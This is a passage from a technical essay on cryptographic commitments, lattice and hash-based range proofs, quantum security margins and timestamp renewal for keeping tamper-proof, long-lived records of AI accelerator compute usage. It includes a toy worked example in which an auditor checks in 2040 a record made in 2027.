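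A program that adds up computing hours could fail in the same way. If it stored the total in 24 bits, 21 million hours would wrap round to about 4.2 million, and the owner could produce a valid proof that the fleet was under the limit. The proof system can also contain mistakes. *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug* describes a flaw that the security firm OtterSec disclosed in six systems, including Binius64, in March 2026. Each system left a value out of the Fiat–Shamir hash, so a prover could choose that value after seeing the challenge. The archive should therefore keep the exact program and verifier software with the proofs, so that people can later tell which proofs a newly discovered bug affects.

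### When the prover has a quantum computer

Ordinary binding rules out two openings of one commitment, but a quantum attacker might still be able to choose the value after committing. It could publish a commitment while holding a superposition of openings, then steer the superposition towards the value it wanted to claim. Measuring would give it one opening and destroy the rest, so it would never have two, and the commitment would still satisfy the ordinary definition. In 2014 Andris Ambainis, Ansis Rosmanis and Dominique Unruh showed, in an idealised model, that commitments with this weakness can exist.

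Unruh's stronger definition, collapse-binding, excludes them. An attacker gives a referee a superposition of valid openings, and the referee either measures the committed value or leaves it alone before returning the superposition. The scheme is collapse-binding if the attacker can't tell whether the referee measured. If only one value was possible in practice, the measurement changes nothing. Unruh proved in 2016 that an ideal random function gives collapse-binding commitments, and that the way SHA-256 chains its blocks preserves the underlying property. That SHA-256's compression step has this property is an assumption, as is ordinary collision resistance.

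The daily commitments hardly need collapse-binding, because the accelerators are ordinary computers that choose a single count and random value. To cheat, the owner would have to find a second opening for an existing commitment. But the owner builds the STARK's Merkle trees, so a STARK made after the break date does depend on collapse-binding.

Fiat–Shamir needs a separate argument. Many classical security proofs rewind the prover to an earlier moment and give it a different challenge. A quantum prover's state can't be copied, and measuring it may disturb it, so rewinding can fail. The prover can also evaluate the hash function on a superposition of inputs. *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug* summarises what researchers have proved about this:

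- In 2019, Chiesa, Manohar and Spooner showed that hash-based proofs of this type remain sound against such provers if a cheating prover has only a small chance of recovering in any single round.
- Block and co-authors proved the required property for FRI and for a model of the prover Plonky2. For RISC Zero they gave only a sketch.
- A more general framework followed in late 2025.

Nobody has yet shown for each deployed system that its actual code meets the conditions of these theorems.

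The proof also needs a larger security margin. A cheating prover can keep changing its table until the hash selects only places that look correct. Grover's algorithm speeds up this search, so it might break a proof with 100 bits of security in about 2^50 quantum steps. Starknet lists 96 to 100 bits for five current provers. At one step per microsecond, which is unrealistically fast, 2^50 steps would take 36 years on one machine, or under four years on 100 machines. With 128 bits, one machine would need almost 600,000 years. This is a good reason to require at least 128 bits for proofs whose dates may be lost.

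### Hash functions after the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A new attack that runs on ordinary computers could also break hash functions, and a result from October 2026 made some people wonder about this. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) as the claim that solving Boolean satisfiability problems takes exponential time in the worst case. Solving one means deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. OpenAI and Anthropic both published refutations, and a month later *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler one. The search for an input that produces a given SHA-256 hash can be written as such a formula, so the result bears on hash functions in principle.

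The refutation has very little practical bearing on them, because it concerns how running times grow as formulas become very large. A formula for one SHA-256 block has at least 23,000 variables, and trying every 32-byte random value takes 2^256 steps. At that size, a satisfiability algorithm that takes 2^(n/90) steps on n variables would only match brute force. An exponent that eventually grows more slowly than n could still be far larger than n/90 at 23,000 variables.

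kjfriedo, in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, a reader's news item on the Czech site Root.cz, reports that researchers in Bochum have already built on this result to find an algorithm for ordinary computers that computes discrete logarithms on a b-bit curve in about 2^(O(b/(log b)^(1/4))) steps. For large enough curves, this is faster than Pollard's method. kjfriedo adds that none of the work gives a concrete estimate of how much computation an attack on P-256 would take. If the hidden constant were 1, the exponent for a 256-bit curve would be about 152, compared with 128 for Pollard's method, so the formula alone doesn't explain the recent official warnings about these curves.

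Those warnings include nothing comparable about hashes. The NSA's list of algorithms to look for, which Valsorda quotes, includes several kinds of signature, curve and key exchange but no hash function. This omission is only weak evidence that hashes are safer, because the list covers only key establishment, signatures and certificates.

Before the refutation, Aumasson (2026) argued in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* that AI would not break symmetric cryptography, the family that includes hash functions. Anthropic's model had just improved an attack on the cipher AES, but only on a version reduced from ten rounds to seven. Ivezic reports that the same research improved attacks on SHA-1, a predecessor of SHA-256, by less than a factor of ten.

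To guard against a weakness in SHA-256, an owner could also publish a SHA-3 hash of each opening. SHA-3 has a very different internal design, and a forger would need a false opening that matched both hashes. The second hash would double the size of the commitments to about 1.2 GB over five years. It would not improve secrecy, because a weakness in either function could reveal the counts.

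## Lattice commitments and range proofs

Lattice commitments can be added together like Pedersen commitments, and nobody knows a quantum algorithm that breaks them. They are much larger, though, and must be larger still for the verifier to add up 910,000 of them. In the example fleet, five years of lattice commitments take up 14 to 176 GB, depending on the design, compared with 0.6 GB for Pedersen commitments. A quarterly range proof takes about 30 KB. Cryptographers also have less reason to trust lattices than hash functions, and in July 2026 an AI model found a serious weakness in a lattice signature scheme. Hash commitments are therefore the safer basis for a 20-year record, but lattice commitments can supplement them.

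### Short integer solutions and learning with errors

A tiny case of the short integer solution problem (SIS) is to multiply 1, 23 and 41 by small whole numbers, not all zero, so that the results add up to a multiple of 97. The multipliers 3, 1 and −3 work, because 3 + 23 − 123 = −97. In a real case, a column of over a thousand numbers replaces each of the three, and the same multipliers have to work in every row. Written with a matrix A, the task is to find a nonzero whole-number vector x with Ax = 0 modulo q whose length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is at most some bound β. Without the bound, school algebra would solve it. All the whole-number vectors with Ax = 0 modulo q form a regular grid, or lattice, and SIS is the problem of finding a short nonzero vector in it.

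The other problem is learning with errors (LWE). Suppose the secret is 14. Modulo 97, 23 × 14 is 31 and 41 × 14 is 89, but someone adds small errors and publishes 32 and 88. An attacker can find a single secret number by trying all 97 values. With over a thousand secret numbers, the usual method of eliminating unknowns also combines the errors, which soon become large enough to hide the answer. Cryptographers assume that nobody can even tell the published results from random numbers.

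Practical schemes use Module-SIS and Module-LWE, in which polynomials replace the single numbers. This makes the public matrices smaller and the arithmetic faster, but gives the lattices extra structure that an attacker might exploit.

### One commitment in two equations

The commitment that most later work builds on comes from Baum, Damgård and colleagues, in *More efficient commitments from structured lattice assumptions*, published in 2018. To commit to m, the accelerator picks a random vector r with small entries and publishes

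t₀ = B₀r and t₁ = b₁ · r + m,

where the matrix B₀ and the vector b₁ are public and random. The opening is m and r. The verifier checks both equations and also checks that r is short.

In a toy version modulo 97, r has three entries, each −1, 0 or 1, and

t₀ = r₁ + 23r₂ + 41r₃ and t₁ = 12r₁ + 7r₂ + 77r₃ + m.

An accelerator that ran for 9 hours publishes the commitment (19, 91), using r = (1, −1, 1). Its owner could try to open the commitment as 3 hours with r = (4, 0, −2), which satisfies both equations, but the verifier rejects it because 4 and −2 are too large. The false vector is the true one plus (3, 1, −3), the SIS solution from above. Two short openings of one commitment always differ by an SIS solution, so the commitment is binding as long as SIS is hard.

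A shared solution is as dangerous for lattice commitments as a shared exponent for Pedersen commitments. Adding (3, 1, −3) to r lowers the claimed count by 6 hours in every commitment that uses these public numbers. An owner who found a suitable short vector for the real B₀ and b₁ could reuse it across the whole archive.

Hiding depends on LWE, because B₀r and b₁ · r together look random to anyone who can't solve it. The toy version hides nothing, since anyone can try all 27 possible vectors. *Practical Product Proofs for Lattice Commitments* (Attema, Lyubashevsky and Seiler, 2020) uses parameters that give r 2,688 entries.

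### Parameters that favour hiding or binding

Baum and colleagues' commitment scheme can be hiding or binding even against an attacker with unlimited computing power, but it is most efficient when both properties rest on computational assumptions. Which version results depends on how many short vectors r there are for each possible commitment.

The designer can make hiding unconditional by lengthening r until every value of m has many short vectors that fit the commitment. At Attema and colleagues' modulus, r would need roughly ten times as many entries. *Zero-Knowledge Password Policy Check from Lattices* (2018) uses an older commitment of this kind, which hides the message statistically and is binding only if SIS is hard.

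Binding is unconditional when there are few enough short vectors. Attema and colleagues' parameters allow about 2^4,260 vectors r and 2^40,960 values of t₀, so a random B₀ almost certainly maps no two of these vectors to the same value. This requires a modulus for which short polynomials have inverses, as in the 2018 scheme. An owner who has to reveal r itself, with every entry −1, 0 or 1, therefore can't change a day's count even if someone later solves SIS.

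This protection doesn't extend to the usual zero-knowledge proofs, which keep r hidden and show only that the prover knows a much longer vector that nearly fits. Many false vectors exist at those lengths, and only the difficulty of SIS stops an owner from finding one.

### Adding up 910,000 commitments

If the toy accelerator runs for one hour the next day and uses r = (0, 1, 1), it publishes (64, 85). Adding the two commitments gives (83, 79), which commits to 10 hours with r = (1, 0, 2). Because the entries of r add up too, the verifier now has to accept values up to 2. After four days it would have to accept values up to 4, and the false vector (4, 1, −1), which opens (83, 79) to 4 hours, would pass.

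In Attema and colleagues' scheme, a single vector r has a length of about 41. Its entries are as often negative as positive, so they largely cancel when many such vectors are added. The sum of 910,000 of them is therefore only about √910,000, or 954, times as long as one, and a typical entry of the sum is around 750.

The SIS bound has to rise by the same factor of 954, from close to 2^32 to almost 2^42. It starts that high because the security proof has to allow for the longer vectors that a zero-knowledge proof establishes. The modulus q has to stay above the bound, or (q, 0, 0, …) would be a valid solution, so q grows from 32 bits to about 43.

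A larger bound makes SIS easier, and a larger modulus makes LWE easier because the errors become smaller relative to it. By the standard rule of thumb, keeping the original security level takes 13 rows of polynomials in B₀ instead of 10, and 28 polynomials in r instead of 21. Each commitment then contains 14 polynomials, each with 128 coefficients of 43 bits, and takes up 9,632 bytes instead of 5,632.

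One way to save space is to use an exact proof that the combined r is as short as an honest one would be. The SIS bound then falls to about 2^16, so roughly 2 KB per commitment would be enough. Another is to commit to many values with the same r. Lyubashevsky, Nguyen and Plançon point out in *Lattice-Based Zero-Knowledge Proofs and Applications* that a committer who starts with an r with enough entries can append further values with little extra data. An accelerator could publish t₀ once a quarter and add one polynomial of 688 bytes each day. The fleet's total would then include only 10,000 random vectors, one per accelerator. However, revealing r to open one day would open that accelerator's whole quarter, so the owner would have to answer questions about single days with zero-knowledge proofs.

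| Commitment | Size per day | Five years |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 | 32 bytes | 0.58 GB |
| Pedersen | 33 bytes | 0.6 GB |
| Lattice, one random vector per quarter | 688 bytes, plus 8.9 KB a quarter | 14 GB |
| Lattice, with exact proofs | about 2 KB | 37 GB |
| Lattice, without room for adding | 5.6 KB | 103 GB |
| Lattice, enlarged for quarterly sums | 9.6 KB | 176 GB |

The lattice rows are estimates from one set of published parameters, and a specialist could probably improve on them. Even the largest archive fits on an ordinary disk. Adding up a quarter's commitments takes about 1.6 billion additions, which a single processor can do in seconds.

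### How a lattice range proof works

The owner first shows that it knows a short r, much as an ML-DSA signer uses its private key. It sends w = B₀y for a random masking vector y, receives a challenge c with small coefficients, and answers with z = y + cr. The verifier checks that z is short and that B₀z = w + ct₀.

As in ML-DSA, the owner uses rejection sampling, which means discarding some answers and starting again. Suppose y is a single number between −10 and 10 and cr is −1, 0 or 1. An answer of 11 would reveal that cr is 1. If the owner discards every answer outside −9 to 9, each remaining value is equally likely whatever cr was. Attema and colleagues draw y from a bell curve instead of a flat range and keep about one attempt in three.

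Next, the owner shows that the committed number fits in 32 bits. It writes the bits into a polynomial m with separate slots, so that multiplying two polynomials multiplies them slot by slot. Every slot contains 0 or 1 exactly when m(1 − m) = 0. From z, the verifier computes

f = b₁ · z − ct₁ = a − cm, where a = b₁ · y,

which is a masked version of m. Multiplying f by f + c gives

a² + ca(1 − 2m) − c²m(1 − m).

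The last term is zero if every slot contains a bit. The owner commits to the other two terms before it learns the challenge c, and the verifier checks that no other term remains. If any slot contained something other than a bit, the check would pass for only a few values of c.

Nguyen (2025), in *Lattice-Based Zero-Knowledge Proofs (II)*, describes a test that avoids the slots. A list b of whole numbers contains only bits if the inner product of b and b − 1 is zero. For (1, 0, 0, 1) it is 0, and for (1, 0, 0, 2), which contains a non-bit, it is 2. No whole number gives a negative term, so nonzero terms can't cancel. Their sum could still wrap around to zero modulo q, but the prover rules this out with an efficient approximate proof that the entries are not huge.

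To show that v is within the quarterly limit L, the owner commits to the bits of v and of L − v and proves that they match the combined commitment. With the enlarged parameters, Attema and colleagues' size formula gives about 30 KB for these commitments and the proof, or about 0.6 MB for 20 quarters. A Bulletproof for the same claim takes 672 bytes, and a STARK takes 1 or 2 MB.

### Proof sizes before 2025

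Researchers measured most of the early progress on one standard task, proving knowledge of a short vector with 2,048 entries. Seiler (2023), in *LaBRADOR*, a talk, gives this history:

| Year | Proof size |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 3.8 MB |
| 2019 | 384 KB |
| 2020 | 53 KB |
| 2021 | 33 KB |
| 2022 | 14 KB |

The first of these methods descends from a 1990s protocol by Jacques Stern. A cheating prover had a two-thirds chance of passing each run, so provers had to run the protocol about 200 times. The later algebraic proofs need only one or a few runs.

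Range proofs shrank in the same period. With Attema and colleagues' method, a 32-bit range proof took 5.9 KB, plus 5.5 KB for the commitment. Also in 2020, Lyubashevsky, Nguyen and Seiler's *Practical Lattice-Based Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Integer Relations* proved sums and products of committed integers with proofs 100 to 1,000 times smaller than those of a 2018 lattice system. It reported running times at least ten times shorter than those of any other quantum-safe scheme. Its proofs grow in proportion to the number of bits, whereas a Bulletproof grows only with the logarithm of that number. *Succinct Hash-Based Arbitrary-Range Proofs* treats this faster growth as a drawback for permanent ledgers, but it matters little for a compute total that fits in 25 bits.

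The 14 KB in the last row comes from the 2022 framework by Lyubashevsky and colleagues. It proves a vector's length directly, whereas earlier methods proved that each entry was small. About 8 KB of the 14 KB is the minimum for making and opening a commitment, so they thought another large reduction would need better basic tools or stronger assumptions. In an interactive tutorial on the framework, Lugstein reports that proving knowledge of an LWE secret took 35 seconds and 29 KB with unoptimised code. At that speed, an owner could make 20 such proofs in about 12 minutes.

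Proofs about very large computations needed a different approach. *LaBRADOR* (Beullens and Seiler, 2023) repeatedly replaces a proof with a shorter proof that the first one is valid. The final proof is smaller than any hash-based proof known at the time, but its security depends on Module-SIS as well as hashing. Greyhound (2024) commits to a polynomial and proves its value at a chosen point. Its proofs are around 50 KB, according to the security company zkSecurity, and many general proof systems can use it as a component.

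### Proofs from 2026

The most useful recent result for a compute record is the first implementation of the zero-knowledge version of LaBRADOR, presented in IBM's *A Toolkit for Succinct Lattice-Based Zero Knowledge Proofs* (Biasioli, Bolboceanu et al., 2026). Researchers had sketched how to add zero knowledge to LaBRADOR, but nobody had measured the overhead. The toolkit combines LaBRADOR with the 2022 framework and extends an existing software library. Proofs of this family stay below 100 KB however large the statement is.

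*Hachi* (Nguyen, O'Rourke and Zhang, 2026) reports proofs of about 55 KB that a verifier can check 12.5 times faster than Greyhound's. The verifier's work grows roughly with the square root of the data size.

*A Practical Post-Quantum Distributed Ledger Protocol for Financial Institutions* (Yeoh, Boddu and colleagues, 2026) describes a ledger, designed at JPMorganChase, that uses lattice commitments for a problem much like adding up a fleet's hours. Each column is an account and each row is a payment. An account's balance is the sum of the commitments in its column, and a range proof shows that the owner isn't overspending. The standard opening proof doesn't guarantee that r is short, so the design adds a proof that it is. With 1,024 kinds of asset in one transaction, each asset takes an average of 4.27 ms to prove and 0.37 ms to verify, and adds an average of 1.87 KB of data. The whole transaction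 therefore takes about 4.4 seconds to prove and 1.9 MB to store.

*TAPAS* (2026) uses a similar commitment, hiding under LWE and binding under SIS, to add up private data from many people. These designs show that the approach works, but not that it is ready for a regulator to adopt. In June 2026 Communitycoins, who was designing a private currency, could not find a production-ready, well-reviewed range proof for lattice commitments.

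### Why folding proofs needed a new argument

Lattice proofs can also use the halving method of Bulletproofs. The prover wants to show that it knows a short x with Ax = y. It splits A into A₀ and A₁ and x into x₀ and x₁, and the verifier picks a small challenge e. The folded problem uses A′ = eA₀ + A₁ and x′ = x₀ + ex₁, for which

A′x′ = A₁x₀ + ey + e²A₀x₁.

The prover sends A₁x₀ and A₀x₁ before it learns e, so the verifier can work out the right-hand side. With A = (23, 41), x = (1, −1) and e = 2, y is −18 and the folded product is 87 × (−1) = −87. The right-hand side is 41 − 36 − 92, which is also −87.

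To prove that such a protocol is sound, cryptographers rewind a successful prover to collect three answers in each round, which are enough to undo that round's folding. Five rounds require a tree of 3⁵ = 243 complete runs, from which simple algebra recovers x.

Rewinding can fail against a quantum prover, just as it can with hash-based proofs. Earlier workarounds handled protocols with few rounds but not those with many. Lattice versions of Bulletproofs therefore had soundness proofs only against classical provers, even though they relied on quantum-safe problems.

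Lai, Malavolta and Spooner closed this gap in *Quantum Rewinding for Many-Round Protocols*, proving that lattice-based Bulletproofs are sound against quantum provers if LWE, or its polynomial version, is hard for quantum computers. Their extractor records only a solution to the folded problem at each level, rather than the whole tree. Reading a solution doesn't disturb the prover in any way it can detect, because the hash function x → Ax has the property behind collapse-binding commitments. Before each branch, the extractor estimates whether the prover is still likely to succeed, and afterwards it repairs the prover's state. Without this estimate, the number of runs could grow too fast for the argument to work.

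The theorem covers interactive protocols, so a stored proof made with the Fiat–Shamir heuristic needs a separate argument. Folding also loses precision in lattices. In an early version with 32 polynomials, the recovered vector solved the problem only for 8⁵ = 32,768 times y. A later version reduced this factor to 2⁵ = 32, and Lai and colleagues note that some kinds of polynomial avoid the loss altogether.

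### The attack on HAWK

Researchers at Leiden University and elsewhere designed HAWK, a lattice signature scheme (Leiden University, *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, 2026). It had survived two years of expert review in NIST's search for additional quantum-resistant signatures and reached the third round. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The AI model Claude Mythos Preview found and checked the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000.

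For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected work to recover a key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38. Larger keys remain impractical to attack, but they would have to double in size to regain their intended strength, which removes much of HAWK's appeal. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme the next day.

HAWK relies on the lattice isomorphism problem. Its public key describes a simple, regular grid in disguised form, and the private key recovers the plain form. Earlier work had proved that an extra symmetry of the lattice would help an attacker if anyone could find one efficiently, and Mythos found one. ML-DSA and the commitments above use random lattices from SIS and LWE, and their security doesn't depend on disguising a known grid. The polynomials used to build these lattices give them one public symmetry, since multiplying by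 X maps each lattice to itself, but cryptographers accounted for this from the start.

Anthropic said in July that the attack was specific to HAWK and did not affect other NIST candidates or lattice cryptography in general. The National Security Agency would be unlikely to have urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography in December if it knew of a practical attack on ML-DSA, but this is only indirect evidence about the hardness of Module-SIS and Module-LWE.

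How the attack was found is also a reason for caution. The person supervising the model was not a lattice specialist and mostly gave advice on project management. One of the model's agents rejected the decisive idea before another made it work. The owner of 10,000 accelerators could easily run many such searches, which, unlike a quantum attack, need no new hardware.

### How much margin to allow

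Lattice problems have a theoretical guarantee that hash functions lack. If the modulus q is large enough compared with the bound β, random SIS problems are at least as hard as the worst case of a related lattice problem. *Zero-Knowledge Password Policy Check from Lattices* gives the condition as q greater than about β√n, where n is the number of rows. Attema and colleagues' parameters don't meet it, because their β is almost as large as q. Like most practical designers, they chose sizes that resist the best known attacks. The guarantee also wouldn't help if the worst case turned out to be easy.

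The best known attacks search for short vectors in blocks, and the work grows exponentially with block size. With Attema and colleagues' parameters, an attack needs blocks of about 360 dimensions and roughly 2^105 steps by a common conservative estimate. If someone found a way to halve the block size, as happened to HAWK, the attack would take about 2^53 steps, which a fleet of accelerators could easily perform. Withstanding such a discovery would require commitments of about 16 KB each, which would bring the five-year archive to almost 300 GB.

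An owner that could solve SIS could forge range proofs. But if the designer chose parameters with unique openings, the owner still couldn't reveal a false r for any day, so the verifier could settle a dispute by having the owner open the daily commitments. If LWE were broken, outsiders could read the counts.

### Combining lattices with hashes

Hybrid schemes are simplest for signatures. If each accelerator signs once a week with both ML-DSA-87 and the hash-based scheme LMS, a forger has to break both schemes. The signatures take up about 16 GB over five years.

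Publishing a lattice commitment next to each day's hash commitment would make the count harder to change but also harder to keep secret, as adding a second hash would.

A better arrangement is to commit to each day's count with SHA-256 and to each accelerator's quarterly total with a lattice commitment. The verifier then adds only 10,000 lattice commitments a quarter, and the owner proves that the limit was respected with a proof of about 30 KB. Over five years, the lattice commitments would take about 1.7 GB and the hashes another 0.58 GB. If someone later broke LWE, outsiders could read how many hours each accelerator ran in a quarter, but not on which days. The verifier could still ask the owner to open the hashes or to replace the range proof with a STARK.

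Hashes alone are probably enough for the records that have to last longest. Lattice commitments save the owner from proving 910,000 hashes at the end of each quarter, but that proof already takes little compute. The owner could shrink it to less than 100 KB with a lattice proof about the same hashes, but this would save very little space and would mean relying on a second assumption.

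## Renewing old records with hash-based timestamps

Records that accelerators made with elliptic curves can keep most of their value after the break date if someone can prove that the records existed before it. The usual evidence is a timestamp, which an archive has to renew before the cryptography behind it weakens. Timestamps preserve old signatures and Bulletproofs, but they don't stop an owner from opening an old Pedersen commitment to a false number. To prevent that, the owner has to publish an extra 32-byte hash for each record before the break date.

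### Stamping a day's records

To get a timestamp, the owner sends a file's hash to a timestamp service, which adds the time, signs both and returns the result. RFC 3161, *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), standardised these messages.

If the owner sends the root of a Merkle tree, one timestamp can cover all 10,000 of the fleet's signed commitments for a day. Five years of records need 1,825 timestamps.

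If the service signs with an elliptic curve, anyone who recovers its private key after the break date can stamp a new file with an old date. The service could use a hash-based signature instead. It could also publish each root, without signing it, where many people will keep a copy, such as in a newspaper. A forger would then have to find different records with the same root. This method works only if the publication is still available when someone needs to check it (Geihs, 2018, *Long-Term Protection of Integrity and Confidentiality*).

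### Two kinds of renewal

In 1993 Dave Bayer, Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta described how a timestamp can stay valid after its original cryptography is broken. Before the old signature scheme weakens, the archive gets a new timestamp that uses a stronger scheme and covers both the record and the old timestamp. The new timestamp shows that the old one existed before anyone could forge it.

Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch (2007), in *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)*, turned this into a standard, RFC 4998, for archives that may hold signed data for 30 years or more. It has two procedures:

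- **Timestamp renewal** deals with a weak signature scheme or an expiring certificate. The archive hashes the old timestamps and has the result stamped, without opening the records. It could renew all 1,825 of the fleet's timestamps with a single new one.
- **Hash-tree renewal** deals with a weak hash function. The archive has to hash every record again with a new function, together with the old evidence, and get a timestamp for the new root.

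A verifier checks that each timestamp was still valid when the archive obtained the next one, and that the last is valid on the day of the check, so a single late renewal breaks the chain. The archive also has to keep each timestamp's certificates and revocation lists.

The format is well established. Jerman Blazic, Saljic and Gondrom (2011) published an XML version, *Extensible Markup Language Evidence Record Syntax (XMLERS)*. Documentation for the open-source library Bouncy Castle (*Class ERSEvidenceRecord*) lists functions for both kinds of renewal.

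### European preservation services

EU law gives a special status to "qualified" companies that preserve electronic signatures. The European Commission (2025) listed the technical standards for these companies in a regulation of 29 September. According to its recitals, their services should ensure that people can validate signatures ["irrespective of future technological changes"]. In December the Commission adopted similar rules for electronic archives, which should be able to extend trust in a signature beyond its "technological validity period".

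These aims suit a compute compliance record, but the standards behind them predate the post-quantum signature standards that NIST published in 2024. The September regulation refers to a 2019 version of the preservation standard, although a new version, ETSI's *Electronic Signatures and Trust Infrastructures (ESI)* (2025), came out the following month. The European Commission (2025) refers to a 2016 standard for the format of timestamps. A verifier should therefore require a quantum-resistant signature scheme in the contract, rather than assume that a qualified service uses one.

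### What renewal is proved to achieve

Archives used the renewal method for over 20 years before anyone formally proved it secure. Geihs proved it secure against attackers who can work indefinitely and may switch from ordinary to quantum computers, but can do only a limited amount of computing in any given period. The chance that such an attacker forges a chain is at most the sum of the chances of breaking each available timestamp service during its period of use. With 65,536 services, each with a 2^−128 chance of being broken, the total is at most 2^−112.

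The proof assumes that the services sign the correct time, that their signature schemes stay secure until the archive replaces them, and that the verifier has the genuine public keys. The second assumption is the hardest for an archive to meet, because the archive must decide when to renew without knowing when the schemes will be broken.

### Renewal with hidden contents

An ordinary timestamp request contains a hash of the data, which might reveal something if the hash function weakens. Braun, Buchmann and colleagues (2017), in *LINCOS*, described a storage system that avoids this. Its integrity scheme, COPRIS, works on commitments that hide their contents perfectly:

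1. The owner commits to a document and sends the commitment to an evidence service, which has it stamped.
2. Before a timestamp weakens, the evidence service gets a new one for the whole evidence record. It doesn't need the owner's help.
3. Before a commitment stops binding, the owner uses a stronger scheme to commit again, this time to the document and all the earlier random values. The evidence service has the new commitment stamped.
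4. To prove the document's age, the owner reveals it with all the random values, and the verifier checks each layer.

In a simulation of LINCOS over 100 years, with new timestamps every two years and new commitments every ten, the evidence for one document grew to about 500 kB and took about ten seconds to check. LINCOS also splits the document into four shares, any three of which can restore it. It sends the shares over links protected by quantum key distribution, which produces encryption keys whose secrecy doesn't depend on a computing problem being hard. The test network in Tokyo supplied 40 kilobits of key per second.

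The prototype used RSA signatures and Pedersen commitments, with sizes chosen to last until 2116 based on forecasts of ordinary computing power. A quantum computer would break both. The design lets the operator replace them, but the replacement commitment must be in place before the break date.

LINCOS suits a few large documents better than millions of small ones, because each document needs its own commitment and timestamp. Its successor *ELSA* commits to a whole dataset at once and needs only one timestamp for it. The owner can still open a single item, such as one accelerator's record for a day, without revealing anything about the others. *MULTISS* (2025) keeps COPRIS unchanged and spreads the stored shares over several quantum-key networks. TU Darmstadt's *Keeping health data under lock and key* reports that a Japanese hospital operator joined the LINCOS project in 2017.

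Renewing commitments is harder to justify than renewing timestamps. In 2017 Ahto Buldas, Matthias Geihs and Johannes Buchmann asked whether a chain of commitments stays binding if each one is binding while it is in use. Ordinary binding seems too weak to prove this, because an attacker might wait until the first scheme fails before producing a false opening. A proof would have to use that attacker to break the scheme while it was still secure, but at that time the attacker had not yet produced any opening.

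The proof therefore requires extractable binding, which means that whoever makes a commitment must already know its contents, in the sense that a program with access to the committer's random choices could extract them. Under this condition, the chain's chance of failure is at most the sum of the individual schemes' chances. Geihs gives an example in which each scheme has a 2^−192 chance of failure, five new schemes appear each year and the owner renews annually. After 100 years the bound is about 2^−175. Extractable binding follows if a hash function has a similar extraction property, which is a stronger assumption than collision resistance. The theorem doesn't automatically apply to the Pedersen commitments in the LINCOS prototype.

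### Why a dated commitment is not enough

A timestamp on a Pedersen commitment C proves only that C existed on a certain day. The timestamp remains valid even if the owner opens C to a false count after the break date. Gondrom and colleagues warn that a timestamp on an encrypted file may similarly fail to prove what the original said, because someone might find a different key that decrypts the file to something else.

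The repair is to publish a hash of the true opening while the discrete logarithm problem is still hard. For each day, the accelerator computes

H = SHA-256(v, r, s, date, serial number),

where v is the count, r is the random value in C, and s is a second, independent random value called a salt. H goes into the day's tree along with C. To answer a question later, the owner reveals v, r and s, and the verifier checks them against both C and H. In the toy group, an owner who knew the exponent could open the commitment 16 as 3 hours with r = 8 instead of 9 hours with r = 4. But the hash was made from 9 and 4, so the false opening would fail the second check.

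*Proof in a Bottle* (Jakobsson and Finlow-Bates, 2026) proposed this method for splitting a secret among several people. Its hash covers each person's share and a salt, but leaves out the Pedersen random value, r. This is safe in that scheme because the recipients can check their shares against the commitments before the break date. For a compute record, the hash H must also include r, because a given day's commitment may stay unopened for years. If H left out r, an owner could hash a false count today and calculate a matching r after the break date. Including r prevents this because the owner would have to know that r before anyone could compute it.

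The hashes for 18.25 million records take up 584 MB. The owner also has to keep the 64-byte salts, which add another 1.17 GB. Switch commitments avoid this storage by deriving r from a hash, but they work only for new commitments. An owner who still has the opening of an old commitment can add H to it at any time before the break date.

Neither method protects against an owner who already knows the exponent, since such an owner could hash a false opening from the start. This is a good reason to have the accelerator compute H and sign it with a post-quantum key.

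The quarterly total needs only one more hash. The owner can add up the counts and random values and publish a salted hash of the result. The owner could then reveal the exact total years later without opening any individual day. For 20 quarters, these hashes take up 640 bytes.

### What the extra hash costs in secrecy

Without the salt, H would let a quantum attacker read the count. Once the attacker knew the discrete logarithms of h and C, each of the 25 possible counts would have only one matching r, and only the true count and its r would match H. The attack would take one quantum computation for h and one more for each commitment. At the speed in Google's estimate, with half the work done in advance, an attacker could read a year of one accelerator's daily use in two to three days.

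A secret salt prevents this test because the attacker would have to guess the salt as well. The count is no longer perfectly hidden, though, since an attacker who tries q salts of k bits each has about a q/2^k chance of finding the right one. Jakobsson and Finlow-Bates recommend a salt at least twice as long as the hash, or 64 bytes for SHA-256. The accelerator must not derive the salt from r, or the attacker could derive it too.

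### A record from 2027 in a 2040 audit

Suppose a pilot accelerator runs for 9 hours on 1 March 2027. It publishes C and H and signs them with an elliptic-curve key. A timestamp service, also using an elliptic curve, stamps the record that day. In 2030 the archive gets a second timestamp, this time with a hash-based signature, over the record and the first timestamp. The curves break in 2033. In 2040 an auditor asks how long the accelerator ran that day, and works backwards:

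1. Nobody can forge the 2030 timestamp even in 2040, so everything it covers existed in 2030.
2. It covers the 2027 timestamp, which nobody could have forged by 2030. The record therefore existed on 1 March 2027.
3. The accelerator's signature existed on that date too, so it is genuine.
4. The owner reveals 9, r and the salt, which match C and H.

If the record had no H, the first three steps would still work, but the owner could open C to any count.

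If nobody had stamped the record in 2027 and the archive had first stamped it in 2030, the accelerator's signature and the count would still be reliable, because both existed before 2033. Only the date would be in doubt, because an owner who had tampered with the accelerator's clock might have had it sign the reading as late as 2030. If nobody had stamped the record in either year, the auditor couldn't distinguish it from a forgery made in 2039.

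In the last case, the archive has the 2027 timestamp but doesn't renew it until 2034, a year after the break. By then, the owner could have recovered both the accelerator's key and the timestamp service's key and forged a complete record dated 2027. The 2034 timestamp proves only that the file existed in 2034. The delay would have done no harm if the first timestamp had used a hash-based signature or if a newspaper had printed the root in 2027.

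| History of the record | Latest date by which it must have existed | Is the accelerator's signature reliable? | Can the owner change the count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stamped 2027, renewed 2030 | 1 March 2027 | Yes | No |
| Same, but without H | 1 March 2027 | Yes | Yes |
| First stamped 2030 | 2030 | Yes | No |
| Never stamped | Unknown | No | Yes |
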